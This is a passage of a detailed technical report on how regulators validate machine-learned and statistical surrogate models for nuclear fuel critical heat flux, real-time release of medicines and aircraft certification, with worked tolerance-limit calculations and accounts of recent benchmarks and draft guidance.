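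To find the empty regions, reviewers usually ask for a plot of every pair of inputs, showing the validation points and the conditions the plant expects. With six inputs, that makes 15 plots. These show gaps between two inputs but can miss gaps that involve three. Suppose three inputs can each be high or low, and the laboratory has tested only four combinations: all three low, and the three with two high and one low. The plots look full because every pair of values appears, but nobody has tested all three inputs high together. Reviewers sometimes rotate the data in three dimensions on a computer and use colour for a fourth, but in 2019 the staff knew of no method that handled all the inputs at once. They also had no numerical threshold for a sufficient density of validation points, and judged it by comparison with formulas the NRC had already approved.

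A sparsely covered region outside the expected domain needs no further argument. If the region is inside the domain, the developer has to show that the formula is pessimistic there, that the fuel can't operate there, or that the region isn't really sparse. If the developer can't show any of these, they can add a bias, which is an extra allowance applied to the limit only in that region.

The last safeguard is in the software. A code might leave the range check to the analyst, print a warning, print an error and continue, or print an error and stop. Reviewers have mostly accepted the last two, because a user may overlook a warning.

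### Which data set the limit

Reviewers most often see a developer fit the formula to 70 or 80 percent of the tests and hold back the rest for validation. In the draft's part on fitting, however, the staff write that developers have commonly used 80 to 100 percent. A developer who can't spare any data may use a method called k-folds, which involves splitting the tests into, say, ten groups, fitting the formula to nine, checking it on the tenth, and repeating this until each group has been used for checking.

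The validation tests come from campaigns that differ in the pattern of heating and in the channels between the rods. Pooling them assumes that the formula's errors are alike in all of them. If they aren't, a large group of good results can hide a small group of bad ones. The staff therefore have the developer separate the data, at least by how the heating varies along the rod, and for pressurised-water reactors also by whether a channel borders an unheated tube. If the groups differ, the worst group sets the limit for all of them.

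Statistical tests for such differences raise false alarms. At the usual 5 percent level, running 14 tests on groups that are really alike gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ chance, about 51 percent, of finding at least one difference. The staff advise using these tests only where necessary. A false alarm does make the result more cautious, because the developer then has to use a worse group than she otherwise would.

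Regions where a formula predicts poorly can also span more than one group. Reviewers used to look for them by plotting the error against one input at a time. Kaizer later proposed a method that searches three inputs together. In recent reviews, reviewers have used it to find several regions where a formula's predictions were too optimistic and more analysis or testing was needed.

### From scatter to a limit

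Suppose a developer has 500 validation tests. For each test, she divides the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. A ratio below 1 is on the unsafe side, because the rod overheated at a lower heat flux than the formula predicted. Her ratios are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

Five percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. If her two figures were exact, 95 percent of all future ratios would lie above

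1.00 − 1.645 × 0.08 = 0.868

But they are estimates, and another 500 tests would give slightly different ones. The value 0.868 has a standard error of its own, roughly

0.08 × √(1/500 + 1.645²/(2 × 500)) ≈ 0.0055

The first term under the root reflects the uncertainty in the average and the second the uncertainty in the standard deviation. To be 95 percent confident that her bound is low enough, she moves it down by another 1.645 standard errors, about 0.009, and arrives at 0.859. Statisticians have tabulated the two steps as one tolerance factor, which is about 1.76 for 500 tests:

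1.00 − 1.76 × 0.08 = 1.00 − 0.141 = 0.859

This is the 95/95 value, and the limit on the DNBR is its reciprocal, 1/0.859, or about 1.164, which developers would usually round up to 1.17. The heat flux may then reach at most about 85 percent of the critical value the formula predicts. Unlike the bias factor for smokestack models, this margin covers the scatter as well as the average error. A rod running exactly at the limit still has up to a 5 percent chance of overheating.

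Having fewer tests also raises the limit. With only 20, the tolerance factor rises to about 2.40, and the same average and scatter give a limit of 1.24. Splitting the data raises the factor too, because each group has fewer tests. If 100 of the 500 tests come from channels beside an unheated tube, and their ratios average 0.97 with the same scatter, the factor for 100 tests is about 1.93 and the limit becomes 1/(0.97 − 0.154), or about 1.23. The plant then loses some power everywhere because the formula is a little less accurate in one kind of channel.

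If the ratios don't follow a bell curve, the developer can use a method Samuel Wilks published in 1941, which makes no assumption about their distribution. The method uses the lowest ratio in the sample as the bound. For 95 percent confidence, the developer needs at least 59 independent tests, by the same arithmetic as for the pipe in the first section (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent). A developer with 500 tests can use the 17th lowest ratio instead of the lowest.

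Dropping the assumption tends to make the limit stricter. With 59 tests drawn from the bell curve above, the lowest ratio would typically be around 0.81, which gives a limit of about 1.23.

For boiling-water reactors, the formula's standard deviation goes into a separate calculation that also accounts for the core's design. The developer has to enlarge the standard deviation if the formula is too optimistic on average, but generally gets no credit if it is too pessimistic.

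### Forty-eight models, one set of tubes

A neural network could be assessed against the same 34 claims as a short formula. Researchers have had plenty of data to train one since the NRC published the measurements behind a widely used 2006 lookup table. Those measurements come from 62 data sets, gathered over 60 years in the simplest setting, water flowing through a single tube.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, built an international benchmark on 24,579 of these points. Participants trained models to predict the critical heat flux, usually from the tube's diameter and heated length and the water's pressure, flow and steam content. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei et al., 2025) reports on 48 models from 31 institutions. Most were neural networks, and nearly all the others combined decision trees. The NRC entered its own neural network,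 which shows interest but doesn't amount to approval.

On the public data, the best models had errors three to five times smaller than the lookup table's. The models had trained on those data, so the 560 points that the organisers held back are a better guide to their accuracy. Within the range of the training data, the best models' errors on the held-back points were two to three times smaller than the table's. On 219 points from tubes wider than any in training, performance fell markedly, especially among the neural networks, and the best errors were at most two times smaller than the table's. Another 34 points had flows too high for the lookup table to cover.

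The organisers also asked for predictions along ten lines, each varying one input and holding the rest fixed. The models' predictions were mostly similar where measurements existed but spread widely where there were none, even inside the range of the data. The gaps in the data that worry the NRC staff are therefore real, and models that agree well on the tested points can disagree inside them. This suggests an easy check, in which a reviewer trains several models separately and sees where their predictions differ.

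For the benchmark, Le Corre and colleagues drew a convex hull, the tightest envelope without dents, around the training data in all five inputs at once, and measured how far outside it each blind point lay. A hull fits the data more closely than a box does, and this partly supplies the method the NRC staff lacked in 2019, but a hull can still contain regions with no training data.

*Investigation of Machine Learning Regression Techniques to Predict Critical Heat Flux* (Helmryd Grosfilley, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on the same data. The ratio of prediction to measurement had a standard deviation of 17.7 percent for a Gaussian process and 12.3 percent for a neural network, which was a third of the lookup table's. The Gaussian process has appealing error bars, but it was less accurate than the neural network here, and only one of the 48 benchmark entries used it.

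### Letting a network correct an old formula

A developer can also keep an approved kind of formula and train a network to correct it, which researchers call a hybrid model. If the formula predicts 2,000 kilowatts per square metre and the laboratory measured 1,850, the network learns to output −150 for those conditions. In use, the code adds the network's correction to the formula's answer. This appeals to regulators because much of the prediction still comes from an equation that reviewers know.

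In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built two hybrid models, one based on the Biasi formula and one on the Bowring formula, and a pure neural network for comparison. Each network had seven hidden layers and about 9,600 adjustable parameters. The team, from two American universities and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tried 1,000 configurations and kept the final test data out of that search so that choosing the best configuration would not bias the test results. They then put the models into CTF, a code that engineers use to simulate the water in reactor cores, and simulated 2,458 tube experiments that had not been used to train the networks.

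| Model | Average error | Worst error | Tests more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.6% | 4,630% | 34% |
| Bowring formula | 9.0% | 109% | 31% |
| Pure network | 3.3% | 68% | 4% |
| Biasi hybrid | 5.5% | 4,446% | 11% |
| Bowring hybrid | 2.9% | 607% | 3% |

The averages leave out each model's 12 largest errors. They also make the networks look slightly better by comparison, because some of the tests lie outside the ranges for which Biasi and Bowring designed their formulas. The Bowring formula had a root-mean-square error of about 7 percent on its own 3,800 data points.

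The last row would interest a reviewer most. The Bowring hybrid has the best average, but its worst error is more than five times that of the formula it corrects. That error, 607 percent, is almost certainly an overprediction of about seven times the measured value, which is on the unsafe side. One such case in 2,458 barely changes a 95/95 limit, but a reviewer would still want to know whether a reactor could reach those conditions and how accurate the network is near them.

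The team also tested the models on 224 British experiments from the 1960s that were not in the database. All lie inside the convex hull, among dense training data. Even so, the pure network's average error more than doubled, to 7.8 percent, while the Biasi hybrid's fell to 3.6 percent. Imprecise measurements may explain part of the change, since the thermometers located the drying-out only to within 8 to 30 centimetres. But the models ranked differently on different laboratories' tests, which is a reason to be wary of validating on a random slice of the training database.

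Hybrid models have a clear advantage when data are scarce. In an earlier study that Furlong and colleagues cite, a pure neural network trained on nine data points was off by 48 percent, while the hybrids were off by less than 6.4 percent.

### From tubes to fuel bundles

Reactor fuel is arranged in bundles of rods, where water mixes between the channels and spacer grids stir it. Little of the data on bundles is public, so Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, applied models trained only on tube data to eight tests of a 25-rod bundle.

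They first had to remove some inputs. Heated length and inlet temperature are strong predictors of outlet conditions in a single tube, but they can be misleading in a bundle, where water moves between channels. Le Corre and colleagues likewise warn that the link between heated length and critical heat flux in the database is correlational, not causal, although nearly every benchmark entry used heated length. Without such inputs, the pure network's average error on tubes was 11.6 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the 2025 study. Some of the accuracy on tubes evidently came from information that doesn't carry over to a reactor.

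A hybrid model that corrected the 2006 lookup table had the lowest average error on the bundle, at 1.3 percent, but overpredictions and underpredictions cancel in that average. Its average absolute error was about 6.4 percent. In six of the eight tests it predicted too high a critical heat flux, which is unsafe. W-3, an older formula designed for bundles, was off by 25 percent on average, but its predictions were too low in every test. The pure network's predictions were also too low in every test, by 12 to 18 percent.

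Eight tests are far too few to license anything, but they show how differently a researcher and a regulator can rank the same models. The tolerance factor for eight tests is about 3.19. The hybrid's ratios of measurement to prediction average 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.09, which gives a limit of about 1.40, so on average a rod could run at only about 72 percent of its true critical heat flux. The pure network's ratios average 1.17, but their standard deviation is only 0.03. Its limit is 0.93, below 1, because it consistently underpredicts the critical heat flux. Even if a reviewer required a limit of at least 1.00, rods could run at about 85 percent of the true value. The less accurate model would therefore permit more power, because its error is steady and easy to allow for.

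The trial was also less demanding than a licensing review in some respects. Furlong and colleagues computed the error in critical heat flux at the spot where the experiment had shown overheating, which the NRC staff tell reviewers not to do. For how strongly water mixes between channels, they used a value that earlier researchers had tuned to this same bundle, and other values can shift the prediction by more than 50 percent. They also modelled the bundle's grids as the plain kind, without the mixing effect of many modern designs, and a model trained on tubes has no training data on grids of any kind.

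The benchmark's next phase is meant to move in this direction, with 11,077 measurements from rod bundles. The plans that Le Corre and colleagues presented in September 2025 listed "Assessment for reactor safety analysis" last, followed by a question mark.

### What regulators have accepted so far

No machine-learned model of critical heat flux appears to have NRC approval. Westinghouse, a reactor fuel maker whose engineer Jean-Marie Le Corre leads the benchmark, is working on one for pressurised-water reactors. In *Utilization of AI/ML Technologies for Fuel Thermal-Hydraulic Methodology Development in Westinghouse*, Tatli, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe the methods as still under development and part of an effort to qualify new fuel designs faster. They are also building a surrogate that predicts when deposits on the fuel rods will shift power within the core.

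In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Joshua Kaizer, the lead author of the NRC draft, places machine learning among the data-driven models that engineers have used for over a century. He treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than they could learn from the current data. Any framework good enough for a learned model should therefore also work for a physics-based one. This is his proposal to an engineering society, not an NRC position.

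In 2024 the British and Canadian regulators and the NRC published more general joint principles for AI in nuclear work. The principles start from existing engineering standards and tie the effort to how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. They set no test for a fitted formula, so the 2019 draft is still the most specific guidance for a developer who wants to license a neural network that predicts critical heat flux.

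Kaizer himself argues that most frameworks of that sort rest on experience and expert judgement, and so may miss a kind of error that no reviewer has met before. Reviewers using his newer framework start from axioms that any credible model must satisfy and judge whether the developer can reasonably show that each one is true. For a neural network, the hardest to show will probably be that it behaves sensibly between the test points, where the benchmark models disagreed most.

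## Releasing medicines on a model's prediction instead of a laboratory test

Before a factory ships a batch of tablets, its laboratory usually tests how fast a few of them dissolve. A technician puts each tablet in warm, stirred liquid and measures how much of the drug has dissolved after, say, 30 minutes. A tablet that dissolves too slowly may leave the patient's body before delivering its full dose. In real-time release testing, the manufacturer instead releases the batch based on data from the production line, often using a model that predicts the test result from those data.

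A company that doubts a model's prediction can check it by dissolving some tablets, which is much easier than taking the equivalent measurement for reactor fuel. But an error can do more direct harm here than in a prediction of smokestack emissions, because patients may have swallowed the tablets before anyone notices.

The laboratory test destroys the tablets, so the laboratory tests very few. If 5 percent of the tablets in a large batch dissolve too slowly, the chance that six picked at random include none of the slow ones is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. An infrared probe can scan hundreds of tablets without harming them. A model that uses these scans may judge the batch better than the laboratory test even if it is less accurate on any one tablet, provided its predictions pick out the slow tablets.

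### From a spectrum to a release decision

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common guidelines, describes such a model in the *Points to consider* document that EMA publishes. The model uses partial least squares (PLS) to predict dissolution from process settings and material properties. Other models start from near-infrared spectra. A probe shines light on a tablet and records how much comes back at several hundred wavelengths. Water and the tablet's ingredients absorb at different wavelengths, and a tightly pressed tablet scatters light differently from a loose one. Water content, ingredients and compression also affect how fast the tablet dissolves, but the probe doesn't measure dissolution itself.

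A hypothetical tablet must release at least 80 percent of its drug within 30 minutes. The company first needs calibration batches, for which it has both spectra and laboratory results. It makes 30 batches, deliberately pressing some too hard or using coarser powder, because a good factory's routine batches are nearly identical and a model can't learn what slows dissolution from tablets that all dissolve alike. Under the ICH document, the ranges used in development should represent the conditions expected in operation.

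Thirty batches are too few to determine a separate coefficient for each of 400 wavelengths. PLS therefore replaces the 400 readings with a few weighted sums, perhaps four, chosen to vary widely between batches and correlate with the dissolution results. It then fits a formula that predicts dissolution from those sums.

Next the company makes ten fresh batches and compares the predicted average for each with the laboratory's. Suppose the differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Some of that scatter comes from the laboratory test, whose results vary slightly when it is repeated. The tolerance factor for a 95/95 limit with ten results is about 2.91, so the margin is 5.8 points, and the company would release a batch only if the model predicts at least 85.8 percent. With 30 fresh batches, the factor drops to 2.22 and the threshold to 84.4 percent. Scanning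 50 tablets from each of the ten batches would still count as ten results, not 500, because tablets from one batch share the same powder and press settings.

A tablet can also have a spectrum unlike any in the calibration set, perhaps because a supplier has changed an ingredient. The formula will still produce a prediction for it, which may look normal. Software can catch many such cases with two checks. One measures how far the tablet's four numbers, taken together, lie from those of the calibration batches. The other measures how much of the spectrum the four numbers fail to reproduce. A new ingredient that absorbs at an unusual wavelength would show up in the second check even if the predicted dissolution were an acceptable 90 percent. These checks are better than a separate range for each input, like the envelope for smokestack models, because they also catch unusual combinations of inputs.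 They can't catch a change that slows dissolution without changing the spectrum.

If a spectrum fails either check, the company has no usable prediction and can go back to the laboratory test. But if the company gets a valid prediction of 78 percent, then dissolves six tablets and releases the batch because they pass, it has given a bad batch a second chance to pass. That chance can be 74 percent, as shown above. The company should therefore decide beforehand when the laboratory test may replace the model. In the ICH document, staff record, assess and close out any atypical manufacturing event before release.

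The product's file still includes the laboratory test. The ICH document treats real-time tests like any other release tests, with their own acceptance limits, but it also lists criteria for stability studies and regulatory testing. A government laboratory that buys the tablets at a pharmacy has no production data, so it will need a test it can run on the tablets themselves.

### How much depends on the prediction

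The ICH scheme grades models by what they contribute to assuring quality. Low-impact models support development. Medium-impact models help to assure quality but are not its only indicator. A model has high impact if its prediction is "a significant indicator of quality of the product", and ICH's example is a surrogate model for dissolution. A statistical model that monitors a process for unusual variation is likely to have medium impact while the laboratory still tests every batch, and high impact once it supports real-time release. FDA has issued its own edition of the ICH document.

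EMA's 2024 paper on process models, which is still marked preliminary, uses three similar grades and sets documentation requirements for each. Its examples are illustrative, and a company may argue for a different grade.

| Grade | Example from EMA's paper | What the company submits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | a model used to understand or develop a process | a general description of the model and its use |
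| Medium | a model that predicts how evenly a powder is mixed, alongside other measurements and final testing | a detailed description, the assumptions, the type of data and a summary of the validation |
| High | a model that supports real-time release | all of that, plus a full validation report with the data sets, acceptance criteria and domain of validity |

EFPIA asked whether EMA had meant to change the ICH term "model impact" to "model risk". The terms differ, because risk in EMA's paper depends not only on the model's role but also on how well the model performs, how often other measurements check it and how dangerous a wrong dose would be. This is more sensible than considering the role alone, but it is slightly circular, because the company needs evidence of performance to settle the risk grade, and the grade determines how much of that evidence it must submit.

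For a high-risk model, EMA expects the company to report how many independent batches it used and how many samples it took from each, and to show that they represent the variation in routine production. The company has to compare predictions with the reference test and state the uncertainty, for instance with tolerance intervals like the one above. Where relevant, it also has to discuss the model's "edge of failure", the conditions near which its predictions stop being good enough. If the company developed the model on laboratory or pilot equipment, it has to show that the model also works at commercial scale, because a large press may behave differently from a small one.

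EMA generally doesn't want the algorithm or the code in the application. Both can stay at the factory, where inspectors can examine them. As with smokestack models, an independent measurement can show that a prediction is wrong.

EMA accepts that some validation will happen after approval. It may ask for a period of parallel testing, in which the company runs the model and the reference test on the same batches and compares the results against limits set in advance. For medium- and high-risk models, the company also submits a maintenance protocol for periodic reviews and changes. The approved scope includes the model's purpose, type, acceptance criteria and domain of validity. A change within that scope generally needs only the factory's own quality procedures, while a change outside it needs an application to the regulator. This gives companies a reason to seek a wide scope at the start,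 although they have to pay for the batches that support it. Smokestack operators, by contrast, must certify the model again after a significant change to the plant.

Under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, a dissolution model that replaces the laboratory test would have high influence. The manufacturer could reduce that influence by still testing some batches, as in the vial example, but would then save less.

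### A draft rule for the factory floor

The ICH and EMA papers mostly concern what a company tells the regulator when it applies for approval. Inspectors of European factories use a separate guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), and the European Union is adding an annex on AI to it. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to a consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA had hoped to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. Everything below therefore comes from the July 2025 draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*.

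The draft covers models that learned from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. On a literal reading, that includes partial least squares (PLS) models, which predate the current interest in AI by decades. Models that keep learning in use "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should models that can give different outputs for the same input. The draft therefore also treats generative AI and large language models as unsuitable for critical uses. Companies may use them in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for the output.

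Requiring a frozen model makes sense because test results apply only to the version tested. Requiring identical outputs is harder to defend as a safety measure, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The rule does make tests repeatable, so an inspector can rerun an old case and get the old answer. It does not neatly separate language models from other models, since engineers can, with some care, make a language model return the same text each time. A Gaussian process easily meets the requirement, although its output includes a probability.

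A company has to describe in detail the data the model will receive, including rare variations, and divide the data into subgroups where that makes sense, for example by site, equipment or type of defect. A process expert approves this description before testing begins. The test data have to cover every subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence.

The rules on independent test data are stricter than anything in the nuclear or smokestack cases. If the company splits its data before training, the people who develop the model must never have had access to the test portion. The company logs access to the test data, keeps no copies elsewhere and records how many times it has used them. The count helps an inspector judge whether a good score was partly luck. Small firms may not have enough staff to keep developers away from the test data, so the draft lets someone who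 might have seen them work on training alongside a colleague who hasn't.

Under a clause headed "No decrease", a model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well the old process performed. Suppose human inspectors catch 90 percent of defective vials and a camera system catches 92 out of 100 in a test. With 95 percent confidence, the camera system's true rate could be as low as about 86 percent, so the test doesn't show that it is at least as good as the inspectors. To show that, it would need to catch 92 percent of more than 600 defective vials, and the company would need still more vials to show it for each type of defect.

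The clause suits a vial-inspection camera, because experts can establish which vials really are defective. It suits a dissolution model less well, because the laboratory test is both the process the model replaces and the standard for measuring the model's error. The model can therefore hardly outperform the test on a single tablet. It could do so only on whole batches, by scanning more tablets. ISPE (2025), the comments of an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, makes a related complaint that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison is impossible.

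The draft also calls for a confidence threshold. When a model's confidence score is very low, the company should consider having the system return "undecided" instead of a prediction. This helps only if the score falls on unfamiliar inputs, which is not guaranteed. During testing, the company must record which data features drove each decision, and someone must review them before approving the results. After deployment, the company must monitor the model's performance and check whether the inputs are drifting outside the described range. It must also assess whether to test again for any change to the model, the system or the process.

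### What a human reviewer can miss

If a person makes the final decision with the model's help, the company may test the model less. In return, it has to train the reviewers and monitor their consistency, and for critical work the procedure may require them to check every output. Sachin Bhandari, a columnist for Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade and thinks managing the reviewers is the harder part, because companies have more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently.

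He describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. Nobody noticed that one site never got a "high" until someone compared months of ratings by site. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating, and some of those problems should have been rated high.

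ISPE objects to reviewing every output and prefers automated monitoring that flags anomalies to an expert. Bhandari's case partly supports this, since looking at the trend revealed an error that checking each output had missed. But an automated monitor would have caught the error only if someone had thought to compare the sites. The draft's subgroups, which can be defined by site, seem a more direct remedy because they would have exposed the missing packaging data before the tool went into use.

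### Objections to the exclusions

ISPE mainly objects to the annex's ban on adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical uses. It wants the annex to allow these models where a company can justify them. It also argues that splitting uses into critical and non-critical is too crude and leaves "direct impact" undefined. It proposes building on the three ICH grades instead, which would be easy for companies that already grade their dissolution models this way. But the grades alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because regulators could still exclude some models from high-impact uses.

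The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), the notes of a February meeting. At that meeting, industry groups again asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical uses under a risk-based framework, and the regulators replied that they had no current position. By April they had finished reviewing the comments, and Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that a major theme was that the annex should not categorically prohibit specific technologies. EMA then held a workshop planned for 30 June and 1 July to take expert evidence on the question. The workshop announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, asks how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and whether guardrails can reliably contain fabricated data. It also asks whether some critical decisions should be ruled out because no combination of guardrails and human oversight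 would be enough. These questions show that EMA is reconsidering the exclusions, but it has not committed to dropping them.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the ban may not matter, because language models would struggle to meet the other requirements. For instance, only the developer knows what a commercial model was trained on, so a manufacturer can't easily prove that its test data are new to the model. The draft lets the manufacturer avoid this problem by collecting test data after training has finished. Explaining the model's decisions and finding a meaningful confidence score would be harder.

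The argument over language models is mostly irrelevant to a surrogate that predicts dissolution, but the exclusion of continuous learning could affect it. A model that updated itself after every laboratory result could follow a slow change in the raw materials. However, a company can get much of the same benefit by retraining the model at intervals and testing each new version before use, which the draft already allows.

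## Surrogates in the calculations behind an aircraft's approval

Before an aircraft carries passengers, its maker has to show that the structure can bear the worst loads it is likely to meet. Those loads depend on weight, speed, altitude, manoeuvre and gust, and there are far too many combinations to test, so engineers calculate most of the loads. CORDIS's *Optimised aircraft loading simulations* reports that one cycle of these calculations took more than six weeks when an EU project called FFAST set out to speed them up. Another EU project, ALEF, evaluated surrogate models for aerodynamic loads and worked on guidelines for using them, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Report Summary*.

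An aircraft maker can measure loads in flight but can't produce a severe gust on demand, so it relies more on calculation than a drug manufacturer does.

### Analysis supported by test

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lets the maker of a large aeroplane show that its structure complies with the rules either by test alone or by analysis supported by test. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a non-binding memorandum released for consultation, describes the second option as the usual choice, because testing every critical condition would take too many test articles. Engineers call heavier reliance on simulation "certification by analysis", a name the memorandum treats as slightly confusing because the analysis still needs supporting tests.

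The maker first compares the simulation with test results. As in the nuclear and drug cases, the analysts shouldn't have the validation data while they prepare the model. The maker must then establish where the comparison holds, and the memorandum distinguishes three situations. For a new aircraft, the strength tests cover the most critical load cases as far as practical, and the simulation covers the milder ones, so it doesn't extrapolate. If the maker later raises the weight of an approved aircraft, some loads will slightly exceed those tested, but the old model may still be good enough, perhaps with a few extra tests. A model validated for birds hitting a metal structure, however, can't be used for a composite one without new test data, and the model will probably need changes too.

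EASA suggests agreeing on a threshold, such as 80 percent of the maximum allowable strain, and doing more testing if the simulation predicts a value above it. The agency also wants manufacturers to consider the combined effect of many small design changes, each of which might seem too minor to need a test.

Aircraft makers mostly handle uncertainty with safety factors. The European rules multiply the limit load, the highest load expected in service, by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must bear without failing. According to the memorandum, such factors typically come from experience, not probability calculations, and statistical treatments of uncertainty remain mostly a research topic. The 95/95 limit for reactor fuel, by contrast, comes from measured scatter. A maker that wants to be less cautious or run fewer tests has to pay more attention to the uncertainties.

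The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) combines the two approaches in its 2018 guidance on simulating crash tests of aircraft seats, which EASA summarises. The legal limits apply to the load on the occupant's spine and to a head injury score, which may not exceed 1,000. Because repeated crash tests give somewhat different results, the maker multiplies these limits by a factor below 1, based on that variation. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a simulated head injury score could not exceed 900. Only test results below the lowered limit may be used to validate the model. The guidance also separates seat changes that a validated simulation can support from those that need another crash test.

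Neither the seat guidance nor EASA's memorandum was written with learned models in mind. *Regulation Guidance with AI* (Pedrazzini, Pedrioli and colleagues, 2024), from Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), reviews a wider set of documents, including the guide to certification by analysis that Timothy Mauery and colleagues produced for NASA in 2021. The paper concludes that the accepted ways of showing compliance assume deterministic models built on physics and lack provisions for models that depend on their training data.

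### A flight simulation with one learned part

The review was part of MODEL-SI, a research project that EASA commissioned from ZHAW to see whether AI-based models could help certify electric aircraft that take off vertically. The team modelled the Skiron-X, a 22-kilogram drone with a 5-metre wingspan made by Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company. Four propellers lift it vertically, and a fifth pushes it forward once the wing carries its weight. The airflow is hard to model because the front propellers and the wing send disturbed air into the rear propellers, which then produce less thrust at the same speed.

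Pedrioli, Vaiuso and colleagues, in *Flight Simulation Model of a Multi-Fidelity Digital Twin of an eVTOL Drone*, describe a chain of calculations with two main modules:

1. The flight mechanics module works out how the drone moves and what propeller speeds and control settings keep it steady. It includes the flight controller and models of wind and gusts.
2. The aeroelastic module works out how the structure bends and vibrates. It represents the drone as a set of connected beams, which the team adjusted to match a vibration test on the ground. It also checks for flutter, a vibration that feeds on the airflow and can destroy a wing.

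A neural network supplies both modules with the propeller forces. It predicts the thrust and torque of each propeller from the airspeed, two angles of the airflow and the speeds of the five propellers. The rest of the chain uses conventional physics.

The team trained the network on two kinds of simulation, so the project calls the model multi-fidelity. About 2,000 runs came from a fast method that ignores the interaction between propellers and wing. Only about 60 came from DUST, a program that tracks the swirling air behind the propellers and needs about a day on an ordinary computer to simulate the whole aircraft. The team first trained the network on the fast runs to learn the general pattern, then froze some of the network's layers and trained the rest on the DUST runs to correct that pattern.

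To get an error estimate, the team used a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution rather than a single number. Each run draws new weights and gives a slightly different thrust. Engineers run the network many times and take the average as the prediction and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. In a simulated flight, the uncertainty was largest during the change from hovering to forward flight, when the airflow is most complicated. This estimate covers gaps in what the model has learned, but the team didn't study the ordinary variation from one aircraft to the next.

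### How good the predictions were

The team compared the network with co-kriging, a form of Gaussian process that also combines low-fidelity and high-fidelity data. EASA's *MODEL-SI* (2024), the slides from the project's final event, gives average errors for the four models that differ from those in the conference paper by Pedrioli and colleagues.

| Model | Training data | Error in the conference paper | Error in the final slides |
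|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | fast runs only | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| Bayesian network | DUST runs only | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Bayesian network | both | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Co-kriging | both | 5.9% | 3.9% |

The network trained on both kinds of data ranks first each time, but its lead over co-kriging shrinks from about four percentage points to less than one. With only 60 DUST runs, the figures may depend a good deal on which runs are used for testing. Co-kriging also trains in 4 minutes instead of 55 and predicts about five times faster.

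Sixty runs are very few for eight inputs. The box formed by the eight ranges has 256 (2⁸) corners, so the team couldn't have done even one run at each. It concentrated on conditions the drone meets in flight, such as hovering, climbing and cruising, which is sensible but leaves the rest of the box thinly covered. A 95/95 limit by Wilks's method would take 59 new runs, almost as many as the project had in total.

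DUST, the reference, has errors of its own. The team had planned to use detailed airflow simulations instead, but running as many as they needed would have taken too much computation. In the slides' comparison for one flight condition, DUST gave 9 percent less thrust for the front propeller and 10 percent more for the rear one than a detailed simulation on about 180 million cells. A simpler detailed simulation differed from that one by 11 and 24 percent, so it isn't clear which is right. Either way, an error of 3 percent against DUST is weak evidence of the error against a real propeller. *Lesson Learned* (Apicella, Coretti and colleagues, 2024) adds that this type of program doesn't account for air separating from the wing, and calculates the forces on the wing correctly only when the wing meets the air at a small angle.

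The network's uncertainty estimate needs the same caution. The slides give it an average "confidence" of 97.3 percent, but that figure comes from a formula the team devised and doesn't mean that 97.3 percent of results fall within the predicted range. The team noticed that the uncertainty stayed about the same where the errors were larger, and listed this as a possible limitation. An assessor could check the estimate by counting how many unseen DUST runs fall inside the network's stated range, especially among the difficult ones.

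The flight tests were a more independent check because the team hadn't trained the network on them, but the comparison was only qualitative. In steady flight, the simulations with and without the network predicted nearly the same elevator angle and wing bending, because the network changes only the propeller forces. Both predicted too low a speed for the rear pusher propeller, because the conventional part of the model underestimated the drone's drag. The simulated wing vibration resembled the flight data, which Pedrioli and colleagues take as a sign that the model is valid. This is weak evidence, because they had adjusted the strength of the simulated gusts to match those same measurements.

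The project also compared its design with the "increased order model" that Moti Karpel developed in the 1990s and 2000s, partly for certification work at Airbus. Karpel's approach adds nonlinear modules to a mostly linear model of a flexible aircraft. MODEL-SI replaces some of those modules with learned ones. The slides give no figures for the relative accuracy of the two designs, so the project doesn't show that the learned version is better.

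Putting the network into the chain forced the team to change the usual method for finding steady flight. That method adjusts the controls a little at a time and relies on getting the same answer each time it tries the same settings, but a Bayesian network gives a different answer on each run. The network also slowed the simulation so much that it could no longer run in real time in some conditions.

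### The contractor's advice and the agency's position

Pedrazzini and colleagues examined EASA's guidance on flutter and related problems in vertical take-off aircraft, and summed up its coverage of learned models as "Everything is gap!" They recommend that a maker using such a model should:

- show that small changes in the inputs don't cause large changes in the output;
- test the model in every failure and adverse condition the guidance already requires, with enough data from those conditions;
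- report the uncertainty of its outputs and explain the method behind it;
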